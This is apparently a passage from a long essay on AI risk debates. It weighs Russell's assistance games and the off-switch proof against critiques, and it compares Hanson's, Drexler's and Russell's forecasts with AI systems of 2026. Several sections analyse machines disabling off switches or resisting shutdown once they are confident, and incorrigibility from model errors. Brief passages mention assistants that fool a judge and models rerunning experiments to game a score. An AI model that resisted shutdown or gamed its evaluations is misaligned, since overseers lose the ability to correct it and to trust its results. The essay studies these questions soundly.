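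These cases cannot show how often early work succeeds, because people remember them selectively. Szilard is remembered because fission turned out to exist, and nobody knows how many similar documents were forgotten because their predictions failed. The remembered failures of foresight are just as selective, because a warning that prevented a disaster may leave no disaster to write about. The cases can only refute sweeping claims. Szilard's secrecy campaign came before anyone had a workable bomb design, which refutes the claim that people can never do anything useful without one, and his patent refutes the claim that seeing a danger early is enough.

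The nuclear comparison also has its own faults. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that governments can separate peaceful nuclear power from weapons, while the same AI system may help design both a medicine and a poison. They also point out that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, so a plan that worked through a few states would reach fewer of the people who matter. *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ten differences that make superintelligence the harder problem. One is that weapon designers understand the physics well enough to estimate the size of a nuclear explosion in advance. The miscalculated hydrogen bomb of 1954 is an exception, but physicists in 1942 did have equations to check Teller's worry. Nobody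 in AI had equivalent equations for a machine that might resist its owners. That could be a reason to start sooner, because the theory will take a long time, or a reason to doubt that anyone can produce it yet.

Shapira objected to Hanson's use of history in general. Someone asking whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity should work out what the explosion would do, and past rates of economic growth would be irrelevant. Shapira argued that people can tell which trend is relevant only after they have some understanding of the mechanism. Hanson answered that Shapira had only appealed to uncertainty and had offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would change. Both criticisms are fair, and Shapira's also applies to his own side. Anyone who says that AI is in 1933 must already have a view about how AI will develop, so the date cannot be independent evidence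 for that view.

A better test would be to collect every case in which people tried to prevent a new danger long before it arrived, including the forgotten ones, and count how many succeeded. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* begins such a collection, which includes Szilard's patent, and notes that if such efforts have generally failed, pessimism about AI safety work may be justified. Good examples are hard to find. Grace asked Wellerstein whether he knew of anyone else who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He recalled that many people at the end of the Second World War had foreseen wars fought with nuclear-tipped rockets, but said they did little about it apart from investing in the technology.

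## Whether Russell's redesign depends on how the machine is built

Hanson objects that nobody knows how advanced AI will be designed. This objection would not apply to Russell's proposal if uncertainty about human preferences made a machine safer whatever its design, because people could then develop and adopt the idea without knowing the architecture. Similarly, Griffith's work on cracks stayed useful after jet engines replaced propellers because it was about how solids break.

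Some mathematics supports Russell's position. In 2016 he and three colleagues proved that a certain kind of machine will let a person switch it off. Their proof contains no reference to neural networks, search or any other technique, but it relies on assumptions about how the machine chooses its actions, and some designs satisfy those assumptions much better than others.

### Assistance games

The proof belongs to the theory of assistance games, which first appeared under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out people's goals from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a robot should not simply adopt the goals it finds this way. A robot that watches its owner in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not want coffee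 itself. They defined a game between a person and a machine, which in slightly simplified notation has these parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- A and B are the sets of actions open to the person and to the machine.
- T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that actions a and b in state s lead to state s′.
- Θ is the set of preferences the person might have, and θ is the one she does have.
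- R(s, a, b; θ) is the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Chance picks the starting state and θ. The person sees θ and the machine does not, although both know the prior. In each round they see the state of the world, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected value of

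R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Since the reward is shared, the machine gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a machine that took this for ordinary expert behaviour would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and the machine infers that she hardly minds which she gets. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who know a machine is learning from them therefore have a reason to behave differently, and the machine has to allow for that when it interprets their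 actions.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a very small game of this type. The machine is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability for each value it might take. The machine can do one of three things:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over those probabilities.
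- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the person decide.

A rational person allows the action if U is at least zero and otherwise switches the machine off. Letting her decide is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as zero. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

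So deferring is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. There is an 80 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them away is worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that they matter, in which case the loss is 20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking the owner first is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The difference of 4 is the average harm the owner prevents by saying no.

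By contrast, if the designers of a machine on Russell's standard model had replaced the uncertainty with the average, it would value the action at exactly 4 and treat any chance that the owner might stop it as a loss. An uncertain machine must also treat the use of the off switch as evidence of the action's value, because it would gain nothing by waiting if it thought people pressed the switch at random.

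Real people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only while e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. When the machine's probabilities for U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they found that the advantage of deferring is

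Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and the person is good at telling helpful actions from harmful ones. The second is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random. Their example of when a machine should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't, so the toddler should not have an off switch.

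An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible, because a machine that cannot tell which action to propose is of little use. In the simulations, strengthening the incentive to defer lost more value when the machine had more actions to choose from. Capable general-purpose systems have a great many possible actions, so caution may lose the most value in the systems where Russell most wants it.

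### What the proof requires of a machine

The proof needs a machine that chooses whatever has the highest expected value, a stated prior over people's preferences, and a sound model of how people err. None of these requires a particular technology, so the result looks general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the machine in the game could stand for all AI systems together and the person for all of humanity.

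But each requirement limits how engineers can build the machine, and the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the limits are severe. Designers might reasonably want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case. Such a machine also gives extra weight to the risk that new evidence will mislead it, so it can prefer not to learn, and then it has no reason to ask. The proof also assumes that the machine is certain to revise its probabilities correctly when evidence arrives. Exact revision takes too much computation in large problems, so real machines will approximate it. Neth shows that if a machine assigns any nonzero probability to revising wrongly, it does better in some situations to refuse information.

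This last point is less damaging than it sounds, since a guarantee can fail in a few odd situations and still hold in nearly all the ones that matter. Neth's point about misheard answers is more practical. In Russell's example, a digital assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice, and the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90 per cent sure she will like the hotel. Booking without asking is then worth 40 and asking first 40.5. This margin is so small that the assistant does better not to ask if it mishears more than about 1.2 per cent of answers.

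What the two players can see matters as well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) contains a proof that a machine may have reason to disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if she and the machine have different information. Some simple remedies make this worse. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that the machine in an assistance game accepts shutdown:

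- The machine knows the person's values from what it has observed.
- It can carry out the shutdown.
- People never ask for one when carrying on would be better.
- The machine knows everything that the person has observed.

That is a demanding requirement for a personal assistant, which starts out unsure of its owner's values and does not see everything she sees.

One general result does favour Russell. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) brings the problem closer to practice by having the machine use ordinary machine learning to estimate a person's preferences from her messages. If the person is not fully rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. A learning method that produces a single best guess and no measure of uncertainty is therefore a bad choice for any system that acts on people's behalf. This advice is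 useful before anyone knows the final architecture, although a safe machine would need more than uncertainty.

### Whether deference fades as the machine learns

The robot with the box of papers will learn more about its owner over time. The table shows how its reason for asking changes as it becomes surer that the papers are rubbish, with the same gain of 10 and loss of 20.

| Chance the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Owner's error rate above which acting is better |
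|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, calls this problem "fully updated deference" and has made it its main objection to assistance games. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a machine that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. If the machine could only guess or be switched off, it might do best to let itself be switched off. But it could also resist, study people until it had nothing more to learn, and then do what it had concluded they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap themselves. In their game, the machine learns only from the person's decision about the switch. They wrote that with other sources of information, a machine might disable the switch, learn what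 it needed and then decide.

Russell replied, in an exchange printed in the post, that the machine would let people switch it off. It starts from a weak prior and narrows its estimate gradually, so the original paper's reasoning still applies. In his view, the machine defers as long as people can tell it something useful, and by the time they cannot, it should have learned their preferences and have little left to correct. Yudkowsky answered that this does not help if the machine's learning method leads it to the wrong preferences, because it will pursue them and people will be unable to stop it. A machine with a perfect method would not let people switch it off either, though it would do what they want.

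Russell also defended the basic idea of learning preferences. Writing down a method for finding square roots and proving it correct is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number, and in his view a method for learning human values is the same kind of progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method would almost certainly be simpler than a full account of human values, but he did not think anyone had such a method.

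Both men accept that a machine with a good enough prior will eventually behave well, but they disagree about how likely such a prior is. It does little harm for deference to fade if the prior includes people's true preferences, but otherwise it fades just when people need it. How quickly deference fades depends on the architecture. The machine in the 2016 game starts with little information and learns from one person, whereas a large language model is trained on much of what people have written before anyone uses it. If a language model reasoned as the theory requires, it might start near the bottom of the table.

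### When the machine's model of people is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a small programming error can remove a machine's incentive to obey. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, the program has a plus sign where the minus should be. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes it whatever the person tells it. In half of those cases θ is 1 and the person loses 50. Averaged over all cases, these losses come to 2.5, more than she can gain from all the other cases together.

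Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine ignores it. The machine is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, but none of the values it considers possible would make stopping right.

Carey then gave the machine a separate piece of code that always obeys a shutdown command. The person can choose the safe action and switch off any machine that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 to her on average. But the problem comes back if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey concluded that shutdown should rely on one small part that engineers can check thoroughly, because people need an off switch most when everything else has gone wrong.

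In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes making the prior broad enough to contain the truth and letting the machine add considerations that its designers missed. The Slate Star Codex review retells his example of why this is hard. A machine learns that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, when in fact she values it at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence will lead the machine to that possibility if its prior leaves it out, but if the prior includes every possibility, the machine learns only what she valued at one moment on one day. Russell wrote that there was "no working example" of a system that solved this, though he thought the general idea fitted within current machine learning.

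A wrong model of how people act can do as much harm as a wrong list of preferences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one stage the person can put a block on top or at the side. For an L shape both moves are right, and for the other shape only the side is. The robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were alone. When she puts a block at the side, a robot that gave the other shape a probability p raises it to

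2p / (1 + p)

If p was 25 per cent, it rises only to 40 per cent. Whenever p was below one third, the robot still gives the L the higher probability and completes it whichever move she makes. She cannot correct the robot at that point, even though it is uncertain about her goal and learns from her behaviour, as Russell's principles require.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted the L, she could have put the block on top, so when she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants the other shape. They prove that this works, with little computation, whenever each goal has a move that distinguishes it from the others. They write that assistance games in general remain too hard to solve exactly while the machine is running.

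### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games because the computation was so difficult. The machine has to plan while uncertain about the goal, and the work grows quickly with the number of possible goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this work by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person already knows her goal. Even so, the games researchers had solved by 2025 had fewer than twenty possible goals.

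Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, approximately solved an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They used a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. They share a score, which rises by a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and falls by a point each time either does so incorrectly. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are over 20,000 possible actions.

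Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which failed. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful adjustment it built only about 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues added two outputs to the network. One gives the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house, and the other predicts the person's next action. The search uses both to find the action likely to help most.

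The assistant needed a simulated person to train with. Simulated builders that only maximised the score imitated people poorly, finishing about 99 per cent of the house in ten minutes when real people finished 80 per cent. Builders that copied recordings of five real people predicted individual moves well but finished only about 40 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a builder that combined copying with planning and finished 75 per cent. They then compared three assistants on houses that were not in their training.

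| Assistant | House completed (%) | Actions by simulated person | Built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

Sixteen real people then built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest.

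The AssistanceZero study is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal by watching someone, and become more useful by doing so. It is weak evidence about control, because it did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The goal of building a Minecraft house was also unusually clear, since the prior came from a collection of real houses and the reward was a simple count of correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with training on human ratings of a system's answers, the method most widely used for chatbots, because that method did not fit the task well.

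The experiment also shows how much the assistant's design matters. With the same game and the same simulated person, the standard method gave almost no help, while AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the part of AssistanceZero's network that remembers earlier moves, its contribution fell to nothing. Rewarding the standard assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more helpful, but they warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

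### Large language models

AssistanceZero satisfies the theory's assumptions fairly well because its designers built a part for each one. One output gives the probabilities of different goals, another predicts what the person will do, and a search picks actions with high expected value. A large language model has no such parts. Training adjusts its internal numbers until it produces text that scores better, and none of those numbers is labelled as the probability that a user prefers one thing to another. The Astral Codex Ten post found no natural place in this process to insert uncertainty about preferences. Neth also notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of network behind language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

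A language model can still behave as if it were uncertain. It may ask which hotel Alice would like and cancel the booking when she objects. But it might do this only because its training rewarded polite questions, and the off-switch proof does not cover a system that defers for that reason. To show that it was safe, its developers would have to test whether it keeps deferring in unfamiliar situations, and those tests might not cover enough cases.

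In the 2022 exchange, Russell replied that people do know how to make machines play assistance games, and that the difficulty applies only to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He said future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program, either because the combination works better or because developers want it for safety. He pointed out that AlphaZero is partly an old-fashioned search program. AssistanceZero later showed that such a combination can work. But with this reply, Russell gives up the claim that the redesign suits any architecture. Developers would have to choose an architecture that suits the redesign, and Hanson says nobody could know whether they would.

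Laidlaw and colleagues also outline a way to use assistance games with language models, which they had not yet tried. Each message would count as an action. The hidden θ would be a written task description, given to a second language model playing the user but not to the assistant. A third model would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions to find out what the task was. It would have less reason to deceive the user, because the user's satisfaction would not affect the judge's verdict. For a programming assistant, hidden tests of the code could replace the judge.

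This would take far less work than rebuilding the field, because it keeps the architecture and changes only the last stage of training. It would also weaken the guarantee. The trained model would still contain no stated prior, so nobody could apply the proof to it directly. The model of the person would be another language model, which could make mistakes about people, and an assistant that learned to fool the judge would score well.

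Hanson's objection affects two parts of Russell's proposal differently. In 2016, Russell and his colleagues could define the two players, the shared reward and the hidden θ without knowing that language models were coming. Instructions for developers had to wait, since nobody then could have proposed using one language model to play the user and another to judge the result. Not knowing the architecture was therefore a good reason to wait before telling the whole field what to build, but not to put off the theory.

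### One model behind every decision

Hanson's other technical complaint, in his review on Overcoming Bias, is that Russell's redesign would abandon modularity ("Modularity be damned", he writes of the plan). Engineers divide large systems into parts with narrow jobs so that they can test or replace one part without understanding the rest. A satellite navigation system that minimises travel time is easy to build and check because it ignores nearly everything else people care about. If every automated decision had to draw on one constantly changing model of everybody's preferences about everything, an error in that model could affect every decision.

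The mathematics does not require this, because θ in an assistance game can be limited to the preferences relevant to the task. It was a single number in the office supplies example and the plan of a house in the Minecraft example. A navigation system that is uncertain whether its user wants the fastest or the cheapest route could ask her without modeling her views on medicine.

But Russell wants more than the mathematics requires. He says a fixed objective is safe only if it covers everything people care about that the machine could affect, and θ has to meet the same standard. A machine that can act almost anywhere therefore has to model almost everything people care about. AssistanceZero handled its enormous number of possible houses by estimating each block's type separately, which works because the score is a simple sum over blocks. Preferences about a city's transport and hospitals don't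 combine so simply. Hanson's complaint therefore holds for machines with a very wide scope but not for narrow ones, which also least need a redesign.

Russell and Hanson also disagree about how many people's preferences each machine must consider. The original game has only one person in it, but Russell argues that a robot must give some weight to everyone. Otherwise, it would find endless legal ways to benefit its owner at other people's expense, such as pushing into queues. Hanson replies that other people's robots would watch for such behaviour and join together to discourage it, much as people do now. If Hanson is right, a robot could work from a model of its owner and leave the protection of others to their robots and the law. Whether he is right depends on how widely people own such robots, not on how the robots are built.

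Hanson offers Drexler's small services as an alternative, and most of those could keep their fixed objectives. A few might ask questions as AssistanceZero does, and Carey's small, thoroughly checked shutdown code would fit easily into such a system. But the off-switch proof is of little use against bad interactions between services, because it concerns a single machine that decides whether to wait. A thousand services belonging to different companies make no joint decision, and none has a θ that covers what they do together.

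## What was expected of future AI systems and what was built

Hanson objected that nobody could know how advanced AI would be organised, but he and others still made guesses. Russell feared machines that would optimise fixed objectives across an ever wider range of activities. Drexler expected many bounded services, and Hanson expected many competing suppliers whose products would improve gradually. These guesses can be compared with the systems of December 2026.

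The strongest of those systems are general-purpose language models. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, alone or in teams. Several companies compete to build them.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started from what AI systems do for their users, such as translating text or recognising images, and objected to imagining superintelligence as a single mind with a goal. In a talk published by Effective Altruism as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he had described a service as a task that a system completes with limited time and resources. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry than any person has and still only translate text. It would have no reason to prevent people from switching it off, because its task ends when the translation is finished.

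AI services would also develop new services. A customer would ask for an application, and AI systems would interpret the request, suggest designs, then build and test the product. Drexler reasoned that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can also automate AI research. AI progress could then accelerate without any system rewriting itself, while the products customers used stayed fixed between upgrades. He concluded that a self-modifying general agent would add almost nothing to what the services already provided.

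Hanson discussed this in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, February 2019). He had argued with Yudkowsky about whether progress comes in large jumps, whereas Drexler's argument was about how wide a range of tasks it makes sense to give one system. Economists ask much the same question about firms. A firm tends to make itself whatever needs close coordination with its main business or is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Without such reasons to be big, smaller firms are usually more efficient, and Hanson thought AI systems would follow the same pattern.

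Two critics quoted in the post disagreed. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's safety paper, expected services to come first, but he thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task had already beaten systems engineers had assembled from parts. The other critic thought it would be more efficient to merge services if many of them needed similar abilities.

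The critics were right about the abilities. Translation, programming and legal research all draw on the same knowledge of language and the world, and developers put that knowledge into one model. Drexler had expected engineers to get broad abilities by combining narrow ones. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led tests of coding, office work, tool use, cybersecurity and spatial reasoning.

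Drexler did better at predicting how people would use the models. Companies sell AI as a service, and Claude Fable 5 can split a job among subagents that work in parallel. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which appeared by January 2026, Drexler wrote that systems with many components had become dominant and that coordinating them was now central, as his framework had anticipated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed in his newsletter Import AI (2026), crediting Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent.

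Drexler was largely right about how AI systems would be organised, but largely wrong about their architecture. Some of his success was easy because few outcomes could have refuted him. He counted agents as one kind of service, and he was partly recommending a way to build AI as well as predicting one. His riskiest claim was that general agents would offer no compelling value. Companies now sell agents that will attempt almost any task on a computer, which counts against that claim, although these agents still mostly work on jobs that people give them and do not rewrite themselves.

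### Fixed objectives after language models

Developers still follow Russell's standard model when they train language models. They choose a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word or whether it completes a programming task, and a training program adjusts the model to score better. The finished model's user types a request in ordinary language, instead of supplying a cost for each action as with the planning programs Russell described. The model interprets the request using what it has learned from human writing.

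The robot that cooks the family cat is a poor guide to how current AI fails, because a language model has learned from a vast amount of text about families and their pets. Drexler expected something like this in 2019. He credited Russell with observing that written records contain a great deal of evidence about what people approve of, and suggested that developers could train models on those records to predict approval.

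Russell was right that the scope of AI systems would widen, and it widened faster than his eighty-year estimate suggested. Some evidence also supports his worry that machines will pursue a score at the expense of what people wanted. In Epoch's research test, for instance, the models repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better result by chance.

Nobody can yet say whether a trained model has a fixed objective of its own. Drexler pointed out that in reinforcement learning, the training program uses rewards to determine how to change the system, and the finished system need not seek them. But it might have acquired some other goal during training, and good behaviour in ordinary use would not rule that out.

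### Hanson's forecasts

Hanson made his forecasts in the 2019 interview and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). The table compares the main ones with the state of AI in late 2026.

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many competing suppliers with similar abilities | Mostly held, with fewer suppliers at the front than "many" suggests |
| Systems about as specialised as human workers | Failed |
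| Gradual gains in ability | Failed on broad tests of paid work |
| Abilities grow no faster than customers can use them | Too early to judge |
| Human-level AI at least a century away | Too early to judge, but probably far too late |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how quickly AI systems have improved. It collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2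 had succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

Scores on the index rose sixteenfold in thirteen months. But partial success earns no credit, so an agent that does most of every project well can still score close to zero. Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators which of two AI attempts came closer to finishing a project, and by this measure the agents improved steadily even while they were failing nearly every project. Some of the later jump may therefore be slow progress that reached the standard clients expect, though employers would still experience it as sudden.

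Anthropic's results also support Hanson's forecast about competition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 21 per cent, half the score of Anthropic's best model. Anthropic's lead over its rivals is therefore about as large as the gap between its own two best models. That lead is valuable, but far smaller than the one in Yudkowsky's foom scenario.

Hanson based his forecast about specialisation on his theory of intelligence. He told AI Impacts that most of the value of tools, in industry or in school, comes from a large number of specific ones, and he thought a mind was also a collection of many tools that were not fully general. He recalled that researchers in the 1960s had expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything. This was a sensible warning in 2019, because AlphaGo could play only Go. The theory may even be true of the inside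 of a language model, which could contain many small tools. But Hanson did not foresee that customers would be able to buy them all in one product, as they now can.

He had based his estimate of a century or more on how far researchers thought their own specialities had come in the previous twenty years. He trusted these answers more than direct guesses about when human-level AI would arrive, because someone who has struggled with a problem for twenty years knows the obstacles. He added that the method worked only if the field was still using similar tools in similar conditions, which soon stopped being the case. Progress in separate specialities from 2000 to 2019 was a poor guide to what would happen once a single kind of model could work on all of them.

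Other forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022 and in 2033 when asked in 2023. A group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July of that year. The olympiad result is better evidence because it tests a forecast against an event, while the Metaculus dates show only that people changed their minds. Even so, the date Metaculus users gave in 2021 was at least seventy years earlier than the estimate Hanson made in 2019.

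These failures support Hanson's argument that the shape of advanced AI was hard to know in advance, since even a careful economist with nine years' experience in AI research did not foresee general-purpose models three years before ChatGPT. But they weaken his case for waiting, which also depended on AI being far away and improving slowly. Someone who cannot predict what AI systems will look like has less reason to be confident that they will take a century.

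### How large the jumps were

Lumpiness matters here because only a sudden jump would, in Hanson's view, justify much early work. Yudkowsky once asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias in early 2018 with two tests, and he added a third in his interview with AI Impacts:

- two very large advances in a row, since one could be a rare event like a huge earthquake;
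- a few machine learning papers taking an unusually large share of citations;
- an architecture that improves performance by a factor of ten or a hundred, not by about 10 per cent.

The citation test is the weakest. Hanson admitted that if people cite papers according to their rank within a field, citations could follow the same pattern in every field even when real advances vary greatly in size. A jump in AI might then not show up in the citations.

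Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) have since done something close to the architecture test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small versions of the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and the LSTM, the leading design for language before it. They then measured how much computing power each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at one level of accuracy and 29 times as much at a more demanding level.

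The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose the LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where C is computing power, and the transformer's falls in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. The transformer can then match an LSTM trained with computing power C while using only C / f(C), where

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the transformer's advantage by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues estimated an advantage of about 77 times at the computing levels of 2017 and 352 times at those of 2023, even after allowing for the inefficient way developers first scaled transformers up. In their reconstruction, better algorithms made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the change to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of that gain.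 Most other innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

By Hanson's standard this was a very large jump. Its size is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Years of tuning the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis of published models, estimated the transformer's advantage at about sevenfold, or a fifth of the progress made over nine years. Even a sevenfold gain is far closer to Hanson's factor of ten than to his 10 per cent.

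A second jump may have followed soon afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain equal to using ten times more computing power in training, although they cost more to run. Hanson never specified how big a lump has to be, so it is unclear whether this meets his test of two lumps in a row.

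The transformer did not give one developer the sudden hundredfold lead that Hanson had feared from a better architecture. Google published it, so its rivals could use it too, and its full advantage emerged over several years as companies spent more on computing power. Hanson was wrong about the size of the advances, but he has so far been right that no single developer would use them to get far ahead of the others. The result could be very different if a company kept such a discovery secret today, particularly if it already had enough computing power to use it at full scale.

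Early warning is less reliable when an innovation's advantage grows with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues note that such an innovation can look minor in small experiments, so nobody can recognise its importance without first spending a lot on computing power. They also raise the possibility of designs that do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. The tracking system Hanson proposed would probably miss such a design until a company had trained a large model with it.

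### Whether the design will change again

In 2019, Christiano assumed that advanced AI might be built much like the neural networks of the time. That assumption has held up well so far, but it could still prove wrong. Researchers disagree about whether language models can develop into systems that match people at everything.

Some prominent researchers think they cannot. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in September 2025 that language models were a dead end because they imitate people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. Two months later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the models generalise much worse than people do and that the field needed new ideas as well as more computing power. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which learn to predict the effects of actions. The gains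 of 2026 have since made the strongest versions of their case harder to defend.

Ord made a more cautious argument in his 2026 interview with Wiblin. He pointed out that the largest gains had come in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and a model can practise repeatedly. Most work has no such check. To learn to run a café this way, an AI system would have to run a hundred thousand unprofitable cafés. Ord does not know whether the remaining progress will come from many small adjustments to current designs or from rare new ideas. He thinks that if AI is still not extremely powerful by the early or mid-2030s, that would suggest new ideas are necessary.

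The Remote Labor Index is some evidence against the view that progress depends on automatic checking. Mazeika and colleagues used human evaluators because no program could reliably judge an animation or a building design, and scores still rose quickly. But the projects were tidy in other ways, because every agent received complete instructions and the researchers left out work that required talking to a client or waiting to see whether it succeeded. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AI. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AIs manage a real café and a real shop, including their staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments are small and leave the question open.

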